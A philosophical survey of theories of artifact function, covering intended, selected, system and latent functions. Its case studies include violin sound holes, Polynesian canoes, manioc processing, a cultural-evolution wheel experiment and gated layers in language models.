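Millikan's account of derived proper functions offers a better reply. Millikan argues that human intentions have proper functions of their own, which match what the intentions are explicitly about. Sundback intended to make something that joins cloth, so his intention had the function of getting cloth joined. Such intentions normally achieve their ends by leading people to build suitable devices. Sundback's intention produced the zipper, so the zipper acquired the intention's function. It needed no ancestors of its own, because the relevant history is that of the human capacity to form and carry out intentions.

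The device need not work, either. Millikan says that a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener even if it opens nothing, and recalls Christopher Robin's remark about a homemade train brake, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." The remark is funny because he calls the brake very good, not because he calls it a brake.

On this reply, the designer's purpose settles a new device's function, as the intention theorist holds, and the history of selection only explains why a purpose can set a standard at all. This answers Eaton's complaint that it would take magic to put a maker's goals into an object. But like the simple intention theory, it leaves open whose intention counts.

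### Functions that nothing has ever performed

Some artifacts seem to have functions that no member of their kind has ever been able to perform. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017) uses the term "phantom function" for a function of this kind that the artifact's structure makes impossible. Artiga gives the example of the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet against the evil eye. In 2013 the inventor Ali Razeghi announced a machine that would bring the future into the present, and newspapers doubted that it worked but not what it was for. Bug zappers may be a more ordinary case. People buy them to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby, but some evidence suggests that they do this badly and may even increase their number.

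Natural selection cannot produce phantom functions, since it can only favour a trait for something the trait actually does. Griffiths's example of a phantom function in technology is the tapered tail of an old racing car. Because of a false theory, designers thought such tails reduced drag, but neither this tail nor those of the earlier cars it descended from did. Griffiths says the selection took place in a hypothetical environment made up of the designer's beliefs, where the tail did reduce drag.

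This is probably no longer a selection theory. A performance that a designer only imagines can't cause anything. The designer put the tail on the car because they believed it would reduce drag and wanted it to, so the theory is calling an intended function a selected one. Millikan's account of derived functions relies on intentions more openly. The amulet-maker intends the amulet to ward off the evil eye, and the amulet inherits that function although it can't perform it.

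Another possibility is to look for an effect that these things really have. If people go on making amulets because earlier ones comforted their wearers, then comfort is the selected function, and protection is only what the wearers believe in. Griffiths draws this distinction using pigeons whose breeders favour long tails because they wrongly think long-tailed birds fly faster. The tail's function as an artifact is to make the bird faster, but its function as a biological trait is to make people wrongly think it useful, since that effect is what got long-tailed birds bred. When people choose by an unreliable sign of some benefit, as these breeders do, they select for the sign. Bug zappers could have the same history if they stay on sale because they seem to work.

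Preston later proposed a criterion that allows phantom functions to be proper functions. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* rejects it, arguing that the criterion can't explain why the artifact is there or set a standard for it. The paper also argues that the criterion conflicts with Preston's own account of how copies of a new prototype get their functions. The criticism is hard to answer for selected functions in particular, because an effect that has never occurred cannot have caused any copying.

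### Four requirements and Preston's reply

Prototypes became the centre of a dispute in 2003, when Vermaas and Houkes set out four requirements for theories of artifact function and argued that theories based only on reproduction fail the one about innovation. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, later worded the requirements along these lines:

- Proper and accidental functions: the theory should allow that artifacts have a limited number of enduring proper functions as well as more transient accidental ones.
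- Malfunction: it should have a concept of proper function that allows malfunctioning.
- Support: it should require some measure of support for ascribing a function, even if the artifact is dysfunctional or has the function only transiently.
- Innovation: it should be able to ascribe intuitively correct functions to innovative artifacts.

They argued that only an intention-based theory could meet all four requirements, and offered an early version of their own. Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replies that intention theories, including theirs, fail the requirement to separate proper from accidental functions. This fits Preston's complaint that such theories have no principled way to rank a designer's purposes above a user's. If neither kind of theory can meet all the requirements, the requirements may be inconsistent. Preston recommends dropping the innovation requirement because this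 preserves the social side of artifact function.

How serious a problem this is depends on what else one can say about a prototype. A defender of Preston can agree that Sundback meant the first zipper to join cloth, and that it did so, while denying that it yet had a proper function. Preston also recognises a second kind of function, based on what a thing currently does in a larger system. But the defender can't say that a prototype that fails to work is defective by the standard of its own proper function. Houkes and Vermaas present their requirements as design specifications and admit that the choice of them is somewhat arbitrary, so a theory that fails one may be a theory of something else. Intended functions and selected functions are both real features of artifacts, and only a theory that uses one notion of function for everything has to find a selected function for the first zipper.

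### Being kept without being copied

Garson thinks selection theorists have been wrong to insist that functions require copying. Nerve cells do not produce offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a quiet one, and keep crying piercingly for that reason. Garson's generalised theory therefore counts an activity among a trait's functions if, within a population, it caused the trait's differential reproduction or its differential retention, which means that some things in the population last longer than others. The definition could apply to social institutions that outlast their rivals, and perhaps to parts of an artificial neural network.

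Garson's main argument is that the older theory's merits don't depend on copying. If a nerve connection persists because of something it did, that history explains why the connection is still there and sets a standard it can later fail to meet.

Critics reply that the theory gives functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach erode while hard ones remain, so hardness has caused differential retention. Yet a hard rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances, and that rocks eroding separately do not. Neander then imagined waves rubbing the rocks together. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, and critics responded with examples of rockfalls and a rock tumbler, in which every rock can strike every other.

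Peter Schulte suggested that rocks lack competition. When one mouse beats another to a food pellet, the same act helps it and harms its rival. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and even wears away a little itself. Garson accepts the core of this idea but also includes cooperation. In the amended theory, individuals of the same type form a population when their use of some common resources affects each other's ability to use them, and so affects each other's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing. Rocks in a tumbler share no such resource, whereas rival products usually compete for the same buyers' money.

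Brandon Conley prefers to keep the copying requirement and apply Millikan's derived functions to the brain. A connection between nerve cells could then get its function from the mechanism that retained it, if that mechanism has the direct function of producing such connections. Garson answers that requiring copying doesn't exclude trivial cases either. Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smoother bearings fall in more often, so they become the majority, but their smoothness doesn't seem to have a function. Garson's amendment may not handle this case. If a bearing in a gap keeps others out, the bearings use a common resource, and their smoothness would count as having a function.

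If more kinds of selection can give a trait functions, those functions can conflict in more ways. Harriet Fagerberg objects that, on Garson's theory, evolution could give the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine instead of them. Garson accepts that such a conflict is possible but points out that the older theory allows it too. Among water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups works against it.

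## System functions and theories that join intention with selection

Intention theories and selection theories both base a thing's function on its past, either on what somebody meant it to do or on what earlier copies of it did. Preston's second kind of function depends on what a thing does now in a larger system, regardless of where it came from. Preston took the idea from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who was thinking mainly of animal organs.

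### What a part does for the whole

Philosophers have usually assumed that we name a thing's function to explain why it is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, accepts this only for things that somebody deliberately put in place. A sundial has a pointer because someone believed its shadow would show the time. But nobody put hearts into animals, and an artificial pump can also circulate blood, so the need for circulation can't explain why animals have hearts. Similarly, we can calculate a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. For Cummins, the heart's pumping explains how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste.

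His definition is relative to a system and to an analysis of something the system can do. The function of a part x in a system s is to F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to G, if and only if:

- x is capable of F-ing in s; and
- the analysis appropriately and adequately explains how s can G, partly by citing x's capacity to F.

An assembly line can make a product because each station can do one task and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker on the line may whistle, chat and tighten bolts, but the worker's function there is tightening bolts, because only that helps explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, tightening bolts may help explain how it makes one but not the other.

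Almost anything contributes to something, so the definition could count too many effects as functions. The heart's throbbing, for example, helps the circulatory system make its characteristic noise. Cummins replies that this analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ in kind from the whole's, and the more complex the parts' organisation is. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does poorly on all three criteria. Cummins admits that these criteria are a matter of degree and draw no sharp line. Bourgeois thinks such conditions are too weak because they let nearly any effect in a minimally complex system count as a function.

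### A loose nut and a broken part

A case that Larry Wright described in 1973 supports this complaint. A small nut works loose in a car engine, falls under the screw that adjusts a valve, and happens to correct a bad setting. The engine now runs smoothly because of the nut, but Wright thought nobody would call adjusting the valve the nut's function, because it happened by accident.

Under the definition above, holding the valve at the right setting is the nut's function, because the nut can do this and a full explanation of how this particular engine runs smoothly has to mention it. The analysis isn't trivial either, since an engine has many different parts in a complicated arrangement. Cummins could accept the result and point out that a mechanic who threw the nut away would bring the fault back. That is a good reason to say the nut functions *as* an adjuster, just as a fork can serve as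 a scrubber. But Cummins treats "functions as" and "the function of" as equivalent, so he can't draw a distinction that people make easily.

The definition assigns too few functions to broken parts. A part must be capable of F-ing to have that function, so a part that can't F lacks the function and can't count as malfunctioning. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, illustrates this with a deformed lump of tissue where a heart would normally be. On this view, the lump isn't a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning heart.

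*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that the usual case for this conclusion is deeply flawed, and that calling a part dysfunctional can help explain how a system behaves. For example, a mechanic might explain an engine's misfire by finding a valve that doesn't do what a diagram of that model shows. But this explanation treats the diagram as the standard, and something has to make it the right diagram for this engine. The obvious candidates are what the makers intended and what earlier engines of the model did. The paper holds that its account blurs the boundary with theories based on history and may help to unify the two approaches.

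### Parts with no known history

A major advantage of system functions is that people can discover them without knowing who made a thing or why. A circuit diagram shows how a device works by using a symbol for each component, which stands for any object with the right capacity, whatever its origin. Cummins had in mind cases such as brains, which nobody designed, and devices dug up by archaeologists, whose designers may be unknown. He adds that the real and intended functions of social institutions and complex computers may well differ.

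Cummins also imagines a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. A visitor who takes it for a purpose-built sundial is wrong about how it got there but right about its function.

Someone using this method must still decide which capacity of which system to explain. According to MacIntyre, Millikan thinks this makes system functions too loose for biology, since only the proper functions of an organism's parts settle what belongs to its "species-maintaining" system. The problem is usually milder for artifacts because their designs are often available. An archaeologist with no designs and only half a machine would have to guess what the whole machine did before assigning functions to its parts.

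### Preston's two kinds of function

Preston thinks Millikan's theory and Cummins's describe different aspects of artifacts and sees no logical obstacle to combining them, according to a review of her 2013 book *A Philosophy of Material Culture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of plates. Their proper function, which explains why there are plates, is to hold food. But a plate can also stand under a potted plant, or several can press the moisture out of a block of tofu. These further uses are system functions, which explain how a kitchen works.

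Millikan is also a pluralist of a sort. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2002) calls argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and thinks it is more important to ask how clear and useful the different notions are.

A system function can become a proper function. Suppose someone cuts holes in an empty drinks bottle, fills it with seed and hangs it in a garden. The bottle now has the system function of feeding birds, although its proper function is still to hold drinks. If neighbours copy the idea and manufacturers then start making bottles as bird feeders because the improvised ones fed birds, feeding birds becomes a proper function of the new bottles. MacIntyre, who borrows the bottle example from Preston's side of the debate, says the change happens when a new use has spread and begins to redirect reproduction. Reusing old bottles doesn't bring about this change, however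 common it becomes, unless it affects what people make next.

Preston also uses system functions to explain why new inventions seem to have functions. In a culture that stores food in cans, a prototype can opener that works has the system function of opening them, and one that doesn't work lacks this function. Bamford objects that if the cans were too badly dented to open, the openers would lose this function although there was nothing wrong with them. They would, but this is a problem only if a system function has to set the standard for a good can opener. Preston leaves standards to proper functions, so the first can opener has no standard to meet.

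Artiga objects instead that pluralism duplicates functions. An ordinary hammer would have driving nails as both its proper function and its system function. But a hammer can have one without the other. If the head comes off, the hammer loses its system function and keeps its proper one, which is a fair description of what it is for a hammer to be broken.

Pluralists need to explain how to tell which kind of function a speaker means. *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis* reports that Millikan and Neander take "function" in biology to mean proper function when it is used to sort items into categories such as hearts. The same test would work for crockery. A plate under a flowerpot is still a plate because its category depends on its proper function and not on its current use.

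### Selection through a designer's choice

In artifacts, intention and selection are often parts of one process. In a footnote, for example, Cummins describes a designer who sees something do a job in one system, concludes that a similar thing will do the same job in another, and installs one there. What the first thing did helps explain why the second is there, but only because it changed what the designer believed.

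Françoise Longy argues that product testing brings some artifacts under the same theory of selected functions as organs. In the example Bamford reports, engineers crash-test several prototype triggers for car airbags, and one called M12 wins. Longy holds that M12 acquires a selected function because it won through its real effects rather than imagined ones.

Bamford replies that engineers would have no reason to test M12 unless it already had the function of triggering airbags. This shows that an intended function came first, but the test may still have added something. Bamford also notes that the manufacturer may choose another trigger that is cheaper to install. Longy could answer that M12 was then never selected. Bamford's point is still useful, because the effect that makes a version do best in a test may not be the reason it goes into production.

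### Artiga's dual-aspect theory

Artiga puts intention and reproduction into a single definition. An effect F of an artifact x is a paradigm case of artifact function if and only if x meets two conditions:

- Reproduction: x belongs to a type of thing that has a history of reproduction, partly because things of that type did F.
- Intention: some agent with control over x designs it, produces it or intends to use it to do F.

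If x meets neither condition, F is not a function of x. Artiga thinks meeting only one is probably enough for a function, but a marginal one. He borrows the contrast between paradigm and marginal cases from Godfrey-Smith's work on populations that evolve by natural selection. Honeybees are a paradigm case, partly because only some members of a colony specialise in reproduction. Sponges lack this specialisation, so they are a marginal case, but they still evolve.

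Like Millikan's direct condition, the reproduction condition doesn't require rival versions. The intention condition covers designers, producers and users, whose intentions may differ. Spencer Silver, who invented the adhesive on Post-it notes, was trying to make a very strong glue. The notes' current function depends far more on what users want from them and why manufacturers keep making them than on Silver's aim.

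The requirement of control stops idle thoughts from creating functions. Someone who merely decides that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest hasn't given it even a marginal function. But control can be as slight as moving a thing, as well as making or altering it, and perhaps even leaving it alone on purpose. Artiga says that if a gardener knows a neighbour is allergic to some wild plants and leaves them uncut for that reason, the plants acquire the function of annoying the neighbour.

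An effect doesn't become a function just because it leads someone to leave a thing alone. Artiga cites Boorse's example of a hornet whose buzzing frightens a farmer so much that he avoids killing it. The buzzing helps explain why the hornet is still there. But the farmer doesn't spare the hornet in order to be frightened, and nobody breeds hornets for their buzz, so frightening him is not a function of the buzzing.

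The theory also deals well with Wright's nut, which has no function when it first falls into place. A mechanic who finds it and leaves it there to hold the valve gives it a marginal function. If the manufacturer then began fitting nuts in that position because the first one had worked, the later nuts would have a paradigm function.

Artiga plots four objects on a grid, each with one of its effects:

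| | Someone with control intends the effect | Nobody with control intends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The effect helps explain why people reproduce the thing** | Hammer, driving nails: paradigm function | Totem pole, reinforcing cooperation in the group: marginal function |
| **The effect does not help explain this** | Amulet, protecting against the evil eye: marginal function | Rock, blocking the wind: no function |

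The amulet and the totem pole are marginal for different reasons. An amulet's purpose of warding off the evil eye predicts almost nothing about its shape, whereas an umbrella's purpose explains much of its design. The totem pole's effect is a latent function in Merton's sense. People can usually say what their own artifacts are for, but those who use totem poles may be unaware of this effect.

### One concept or two under one name

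Artiga insists that this is one concept of function with two dimensions. A typical bird flies, lays eggs and has feathers. A penguin can't fly, so it is an untypical bird, but it is still a bird in the same sense of the word. Likewise, an amulet has an untypical function.

The comparison works well for hammers, where both conditions pick out the same effect, but it is less convincing when they pick out different effects of the same object. If amulets stay in production because they comfort their wearers, for example, an amulet has two marginal functions, comfort and protection. An amulet that frightens its wearer then fails by the standard of comfort, even if it protects against the evil eye. Artiga objected that Preston gives the hammer two functions, but his own theory implies that the amulet has two, and it has no clear rule for deciding which matters more.

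The two conditions also require different evidence. One can learn what people intend by asking them or reading the instructions, but they may be wrong about why they keep making a thing.

Purely intended and purely reproduced functions do share a role. Artiga argues that each separates functions from side effects, sets a standard, and helps explain why the thing exists. This is a good reason to use one word for both, but not to expect a single answer whenever someone asks what a thing is for. "Function" seems best understood as the name of a role that two different sorts of fact can fill. On that reading, Artiga and the pluralists disagree mostly about whether to count these as one kind of function or two.

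### Divergence between intention and selection

Intention and selection diverge when they do not pick out the same effect of a feature. This can happen in three ways:

- Intended but not selected for: someone with control over the feature means it to have an effect, but that effect does not help explain why people copied or kept earlier instances. An amulet's protection is an example.
- Selected for but not intended: an effect helps explain why people copied or kept earlier instances, but nobody with control over the feature means it to have that effect. An example is the totem pole's effect on cooperation.
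- Different effects of one feature: people intend one effect, but a different, unintended one explains the copying. This would be true of amulets if makers intended protection and comfort kept the amulets in production.

None of these descriptions uses the word "function", so every theory discussed so far can accept them. An intention theorist can agree that cooperation explains why people still carve totem poles, and deny only that the poles are for cooperation. Preston can agree that amulet-makers intend their amulets to protect. Cummins needs neither fact to describe what a part does now, but has no reason to deny either.

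Anyone who claims that intended and selected functions diverge has to specify whose intention they mean, because an engineer may want an effect that the firm's managers do not. People can also expect an effect without intending it. The makers of a laptop fan, for example, know it will hum, but they don't make it for the hum.

Intended and selected functions that diverge can also come to match. If the carvers learn that totem poles hold the group together and go on carving them for that reason, they now intend the effect that had kept the practice going. The two functions still diverge for the older poles, whose makers did not intend that effect.

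## Features that persist because they work though nobody knows why

Sociologists have discussed unnoticed effects like the totem pole's since 1949, when Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions from latent ones. Both are consequences that help a group or system adjust or adapt. Participants intend and recognise the manifest ones, but neither intend nor recognise the latent ones.

Merton's best-known example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi. The ceremonies don't bring rain, but they gather scattered people for a common activity, which may strengthen the group's sense of identity. An observer who saw only that they fail to bring rain would dismiss them as superstition. For this reason, Artiga thinks researchers should not stop when they find no manifest function.

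### Elster's demand for feedback

Even if the ceremonies do strengthen the group, that doesn't yet explain why the Hopi hold them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster complained that social scientists often slid from the one claim to the other. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster held that a function Y, which benefits a group Z, explains a practice X only if:

- Y is an effect of X;
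- Y benefits Z;
- the people who produce X do not intend Y;
- the members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it; and
- Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Elster thought that writers rarely showed the feedback loop. An argument from economics does include one. Managers may follow rules of thumb they can't justify, but firms whose rules happen to be profitable grow while others go bankrupt, so the profitable rules become common. For the Hopi, the equivalent would be evidence that bands that gave up the ceremonies broke apart, or that people lost interest in ceremonies that failed to bring them together.

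The condition about recognition covers two kinds of ignorance. People may be unaware of an effect, as Merton's definition requires, or they may want the effect and notice when they get it without knowing which feature produces it or how. A baker can know that a recipe makes good bread and be wrong about which step matters. Most of the detailed evidence concerns this second, milder kind. Strictly speaking, such cases fall outside Elster's scheme because the makers intend the effect, but the requirement for feedback applies to them equally.

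### Violin sound holes

The two f-shaped slits in the front of a violin let air move in and out of the body. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) worked out how the shape of such holes affects the sound at the instrument's lowest resonance. Most of the air moves near the edge of a hole, so the middle of a round hole contributes little. They proved that the conductance C, a measure of how easily air flows through the hole, equals αL, where L is the length of the hole's edge and α depends on its shape. In their model of a flexible violin body, the sound power at this resonance is proportional to C^1.7.

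The violin's ancestors had round sound holes in the tenth century, and later semicircular and c-shaped ones. The f-hole that followed had three times as much edge as a round hole of the same area, which raised air conductance by about half and roughly doubled the acoustic power. MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* also compares 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona, using technical drawings, X-rays and CT scans. Between 1560 and 1745, their f-holes became about 30% longer, which on its own would increase the power by nearly 60%.

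None of these makers had a theory of conductance. Nia and colleagues suggest that they didn't need one. No two handmade violins are identical, and if makers tended to copy the more powerful instruments in the workshop, the holes would have lengthened even if nobody knew that length mattered. To see whether accidents could supply enough variation, the researchers imagined a maker who looks at the N most recent violins and copies the one with the longest holes. The expected rate of change is then:

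E = (⟨max⟩ − ⟨mean⟩) / T

Here ⟨max⟩ is the expected length of the longest holes among the N violins, ⟨mean⟩ is the expected average length, and T is the time between generations of instruments, set at a tenth of a year. Every measured rate up to 1745 was at least ten times slower than the rate for N = 2, the smallest number that allows a choice.

Two scientists, Félix Savart (1817) and François Chanot (1819), redesigned the violin on paper, with sound holes that differed too much from the f-hole to be copying errors. The holes' edges were about a third shorter than the f-hole's, estimated power was 23% lower for Savart's design and 17% lower for Chanot's, and neither design caught on.

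The calculation shows that nobody had to plan a large change, but not that selection took place, because copying errors can add up without it. At ten generations a year, there were 1,850 generations between 1560 and 1745. Suppose the length of each violin's holes differed at random from its model's by about 1%, or 0.7 millimetres. A single line of copies would then typically end up about 43% away from where it began (1% × √1850), even if no maker or player had any preference. Copying from several violins at once would reduce this drift, but drift could still account for a change of 30%. Selection more easily explains why the holes lengthened fairly steadily.

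Nia and colleagues also allow that makers may have planned small changes. Their proposed feedback is plausible, since ensembles and halls were growing and a stronger instrument could be heard from further away. But they infer it from the measurements, without records of makers choosing which violins to copy.

### Polynesian canoes

The feedback is easier to identify with boats, because a bad boat can drown the people who would have copied it. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain wrote that a very badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two and so never gets copied. He concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (Rogers and Ehrlich, 2008) quotes this passage and cites models in which perhaps half of those who set out on long Pacific voyages died. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points out that voyagers with better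 designs would more often have lived to pass them on.

Rogers and Ehrlich looked for traces of this process in descriptions of traditional canoes from Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. They recorded which of 134 traits each group's canoes had. They classed 96 traits as functional, such as ways of attaching an outrigger (a float that steadies the boat), and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads. To measure the distance between two island groups, they divided the number of traits found in only one of the groups by the number found in either. The distances were smaller for functional traits, so these had apparently changed more slowly. When they shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the traits, a difference this large came up 56 times in 10,000. They concluded that selection had removed harmful changes to the functional traits.

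The symbolic traits are a poor baseline. Rogers and Ehrlich themselves suggest that islanders may have deliberately changed their decorations to distinguish their groups from their neighbours. If so, functional traits could change more slowly than symbolic ones even if they changed no more slowly than they would by chance. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* adds that selection on the functional traits is hard to separate from biases in how people copy.

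Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, revised the data to 65 traits and compared 27 statistical models of where each trait occurs. The models used history (the order in which people settled the islands, or trade between them), the local environment, or both, except for two null models that used neither. Models that combined history with environment received 99% of the statistical support for the traits as a whole. No kind of model explained the decorations well, but only four decorative traits remained in the data, so this is weak evidence that they differ from the other traits.

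On most islands the available timber was narrow, and a simple dugout capsized easily without an outrigger or a second hull. In New Zealand, the trees were big enough to make a stable single hull. Outriggers and double hulls disappeared there after regular long-distance voyaging ended, and the Maori either dropped the words for the parts of an outrigger or used them for parts of single-hulled canoes. These features disappeared once they were no longer useful, as one would expect if their usefulness had been maintaining them.

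Canoes provide better evidence of feedback than violins do, but weaker evidence that the makers didn't know why their designs worked. Islanders surely knew that an outrigger kept a canoe upright, and Rogers and Ehrlich think that builders may have chosen their changes carefully. But the builders may not have known how much each detail of lashing or hull shape contributed.

### Detoxifying manioc

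Bitter varieties of manioc, a root crop, contain compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate fibre, starch and liquid, then let the solids stand for two days before baking them. Boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but would leave enough poison to damage people's health over years. A cook who only boiled them would save a great deal of work and notice nothing wrong. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* reports Henrich's conclusion that people can pass on an effective technique without understanding why it works.

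The chemistry leaves little doubt about the benefit, but Elster would still ask how protection from a slow, unrecognised poisoning kept the women grating. Families that skipped steps may have been sicklier, and so had fewer surviving children or fewer people who wanted to imitate them. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* explains why it matters whom people imitate. If people mostly copied the majority, a small improvement would never spread, however useful it was. A preference for copying successful or prestigious people lets improvements accumulate, and can do so even if the learners don't know what made those people successful. This feedback loop is plausible for manioc, but nobody observed it over the generations in which the procedure developed.

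Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa without the Amazonian method of preparing it, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning was still a serious health problem in Africa centuries later. This confirms that the method protects people and is hard to reinvent, but it doesn't show what made the method persist in the Amazon.

*Shared intentionality* argues that people often need to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it when the usual materials run out or a tool has to do a new job. For example, a cook who has copied a recipe without understanding it can't tell which steps are safe to change.

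### The wheel experiment

Researchers can watch the feedback happen in a laboratory. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille asked students to speed up a wheel that rolled one metre down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. Students worked in chains of five, and each student had five attempts. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements of the weights and the speed of the wheel with each. Afterwards, the students took a test, predicting which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

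Across 14 chains, average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to about 146 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. Test scores stayed at around four and a half out of ten. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't noticeably change how quickly the wheels improved. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where its centre of mass is when it starts. Most of the inherited theories mentioned only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a correct theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other.

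*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon noticed a possible flaw in the test. Students could answer "Wheel 1", "Wheel 2" or "No difference", but "No difference" was never correct. Anyone who assumed that the three answers were equally common would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The researchers built their own wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with speed.

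A third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg, suggests why the results differed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, again found that wheels got faster along the chains, and that scores on a test based on the Lille one did not track speed. But the grades they gave participants' written theories improved over the first four generations and did track speed. They argue that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. They also doubt that moving weights through a computer interface can reveal much about how early humans developed tools.

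The Lille result is therefore weak evidence that technology improves while understanding does not. The later results don't show that understanding caused the improvement either, because inheriting a fast wheel gives someone a better example from which to work out a theory. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* argues that people partly reconstruct a technique by reasoning and so converge on good designs, but *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* still holds that selectively copying successful solutions is enough to improve technology.

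The dispute is less important for the theory of selected functions than it might seem. In all three experiments, people could keep arrangements that had made the wheel fast, and many of them had an incomplete or mistaken idea of why those arrangements worked. A weight's position could therefore persist because of its effect on the centre of mass, even if the student who kept it had never thought about the centre of mass. But everyone was trying to make the wheel go faster, so the experiments did not test whether an effect that nobody wants or notices can make a feature persist.

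### Ruling out habit, prestige and chance

People also keep useless features out of habit or because someone they admire had them, and in a small group even a harmful variant can become common by chance. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases from features that people keep because of their effects.

Researchers can compare a feature's history with a neutral baseline, meaning what copying errors would produce if no version had an advantage. The random walk of the f-holes is one such baseline, and it shows why a long trend isn't enough to show selection. A better study would measure a detail of the same violins that doesn't affect the sound and see whether it changed as much and as steadily. On lutes, the carved rosettes inside the round holes might be such a detail. Nia and colleagues calculate that a rosette changes the acoustic power by only about 10% if the hole's outer edge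 stays the same, so it was probably decorative.

When a feature takes a lot of work, that also suggests something maintains it, but doesn't show what. Habit alone is a poor explanation for why people spend several days processing every batch of manioc, because someone would be tempted to skip a step. But people also put up with great effort and expense for status, and carving a rosette was laborious too.

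If unrelated groups arrive at the same feature in similar conditions, chance and the prestige of any one example are both unlikely explanations. But it is hard to show that the groups were unrelated. Polynesian islanders shared ancestors and exchanged boats and boatbuilders, so ten island groups with the same hull do not count as ten separate inventions.

The strongest evidence comes from removing either the feature or its benefit, depending on the question. Removing the feature shows what it does. When manioc reached Africa without its traditional processing, for example, people suffered cyanide poisoning that the processing would have prevented. Removing the benefit tests whether it is the reason people keep the feature. In New Zealand, large trees allowed hulls wide enough to be stable without an outrigger, and people stopped using outriggers. This second test is imperfect, because a feature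 may linger out of habit after its benefit is gone, and if people do drop it, another change at the same time, such as the end of long voyages, may be partly responsible.

Prestige is the hardest alternative to rule out because it can work in two ways. Later makers might have copied Stradivari's long f-holes only because he was famous, in which case the length was a correlated trait that spread because of his reputation. Or a feature may itself confer prestige, as high heels did at the French court, and people then keep it for the prestige. One could tell these apart by checking whether long holes also spread from the workshops of makers with no reputation.

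### Gated units in language models

AI engineering offers a case in which the relevant experiments are easy to describe. Each layer of the language models behind chatbots usually includes a feed-forward network. In its ordinary form, this network multiplies its input x by a grid of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by another grid. A gated version uses x to compute two lists of numbers, xW and xV, applies f to one of them, and multiplies the lists together entry by entry:

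f(xW) ⊗ xV

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer compared several gated networks with ordinary ones. A gated network needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made it narrower to keep the total number of weights the same. The gated versions predicted missing text better. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

Other developers adopted gated layers anyway. Google's PaLM (2022) and Meta's first Llama models (2023) used a version called SwiGLU, as did the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025). Multiplying two lists of numbers lets a single layer compute products of its inputs directly, whereas an ordinary layer can only approximate a product by combining many units. This now partly explains why gating helps, but it doesn't predict how much gating will help or which gating function will work best.

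Feedback on gating is much clearer than feedback on violins or manioc. Shazeer's comparison with ordinary networks of equal size showed that gating lowered the error, and a developer can repeat the test by training a model without it. Developers want lower error, so the intended and selected functions of gating are the same, though how it works remains unclear. Its wide adoption is weaker evidence of its benefit than it seems, because developers read the same papers and borrow from one another's published designs. A model may have gated units because its developers tested them, or because earlier successful models had them and nobody saw a reason to change.

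## Features taken over for a new function

A feature can outlast its first purpose because it turns out to be good for something else. The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that biologists had no word for this. Biologists used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection had built for their present role and for any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce, however it arose. Gould and Vrba proposed separate terms:

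- Adaptation: a feature that promotes fitness and that selection built for its current role.
- Exaptation: a feature that promotes fitness in its current role, but that evolved for another use, or for none, before organisms co-opted it.
- By-product (they wrote "nonaptation"): a feature that did not arise through direct selection and has no use, though organisms may co-opt it later.

Darwin had already described a by-product that became an exaptation. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the gaps between them help the head pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles have these gaps too, and they only have to break out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the gaps come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them.

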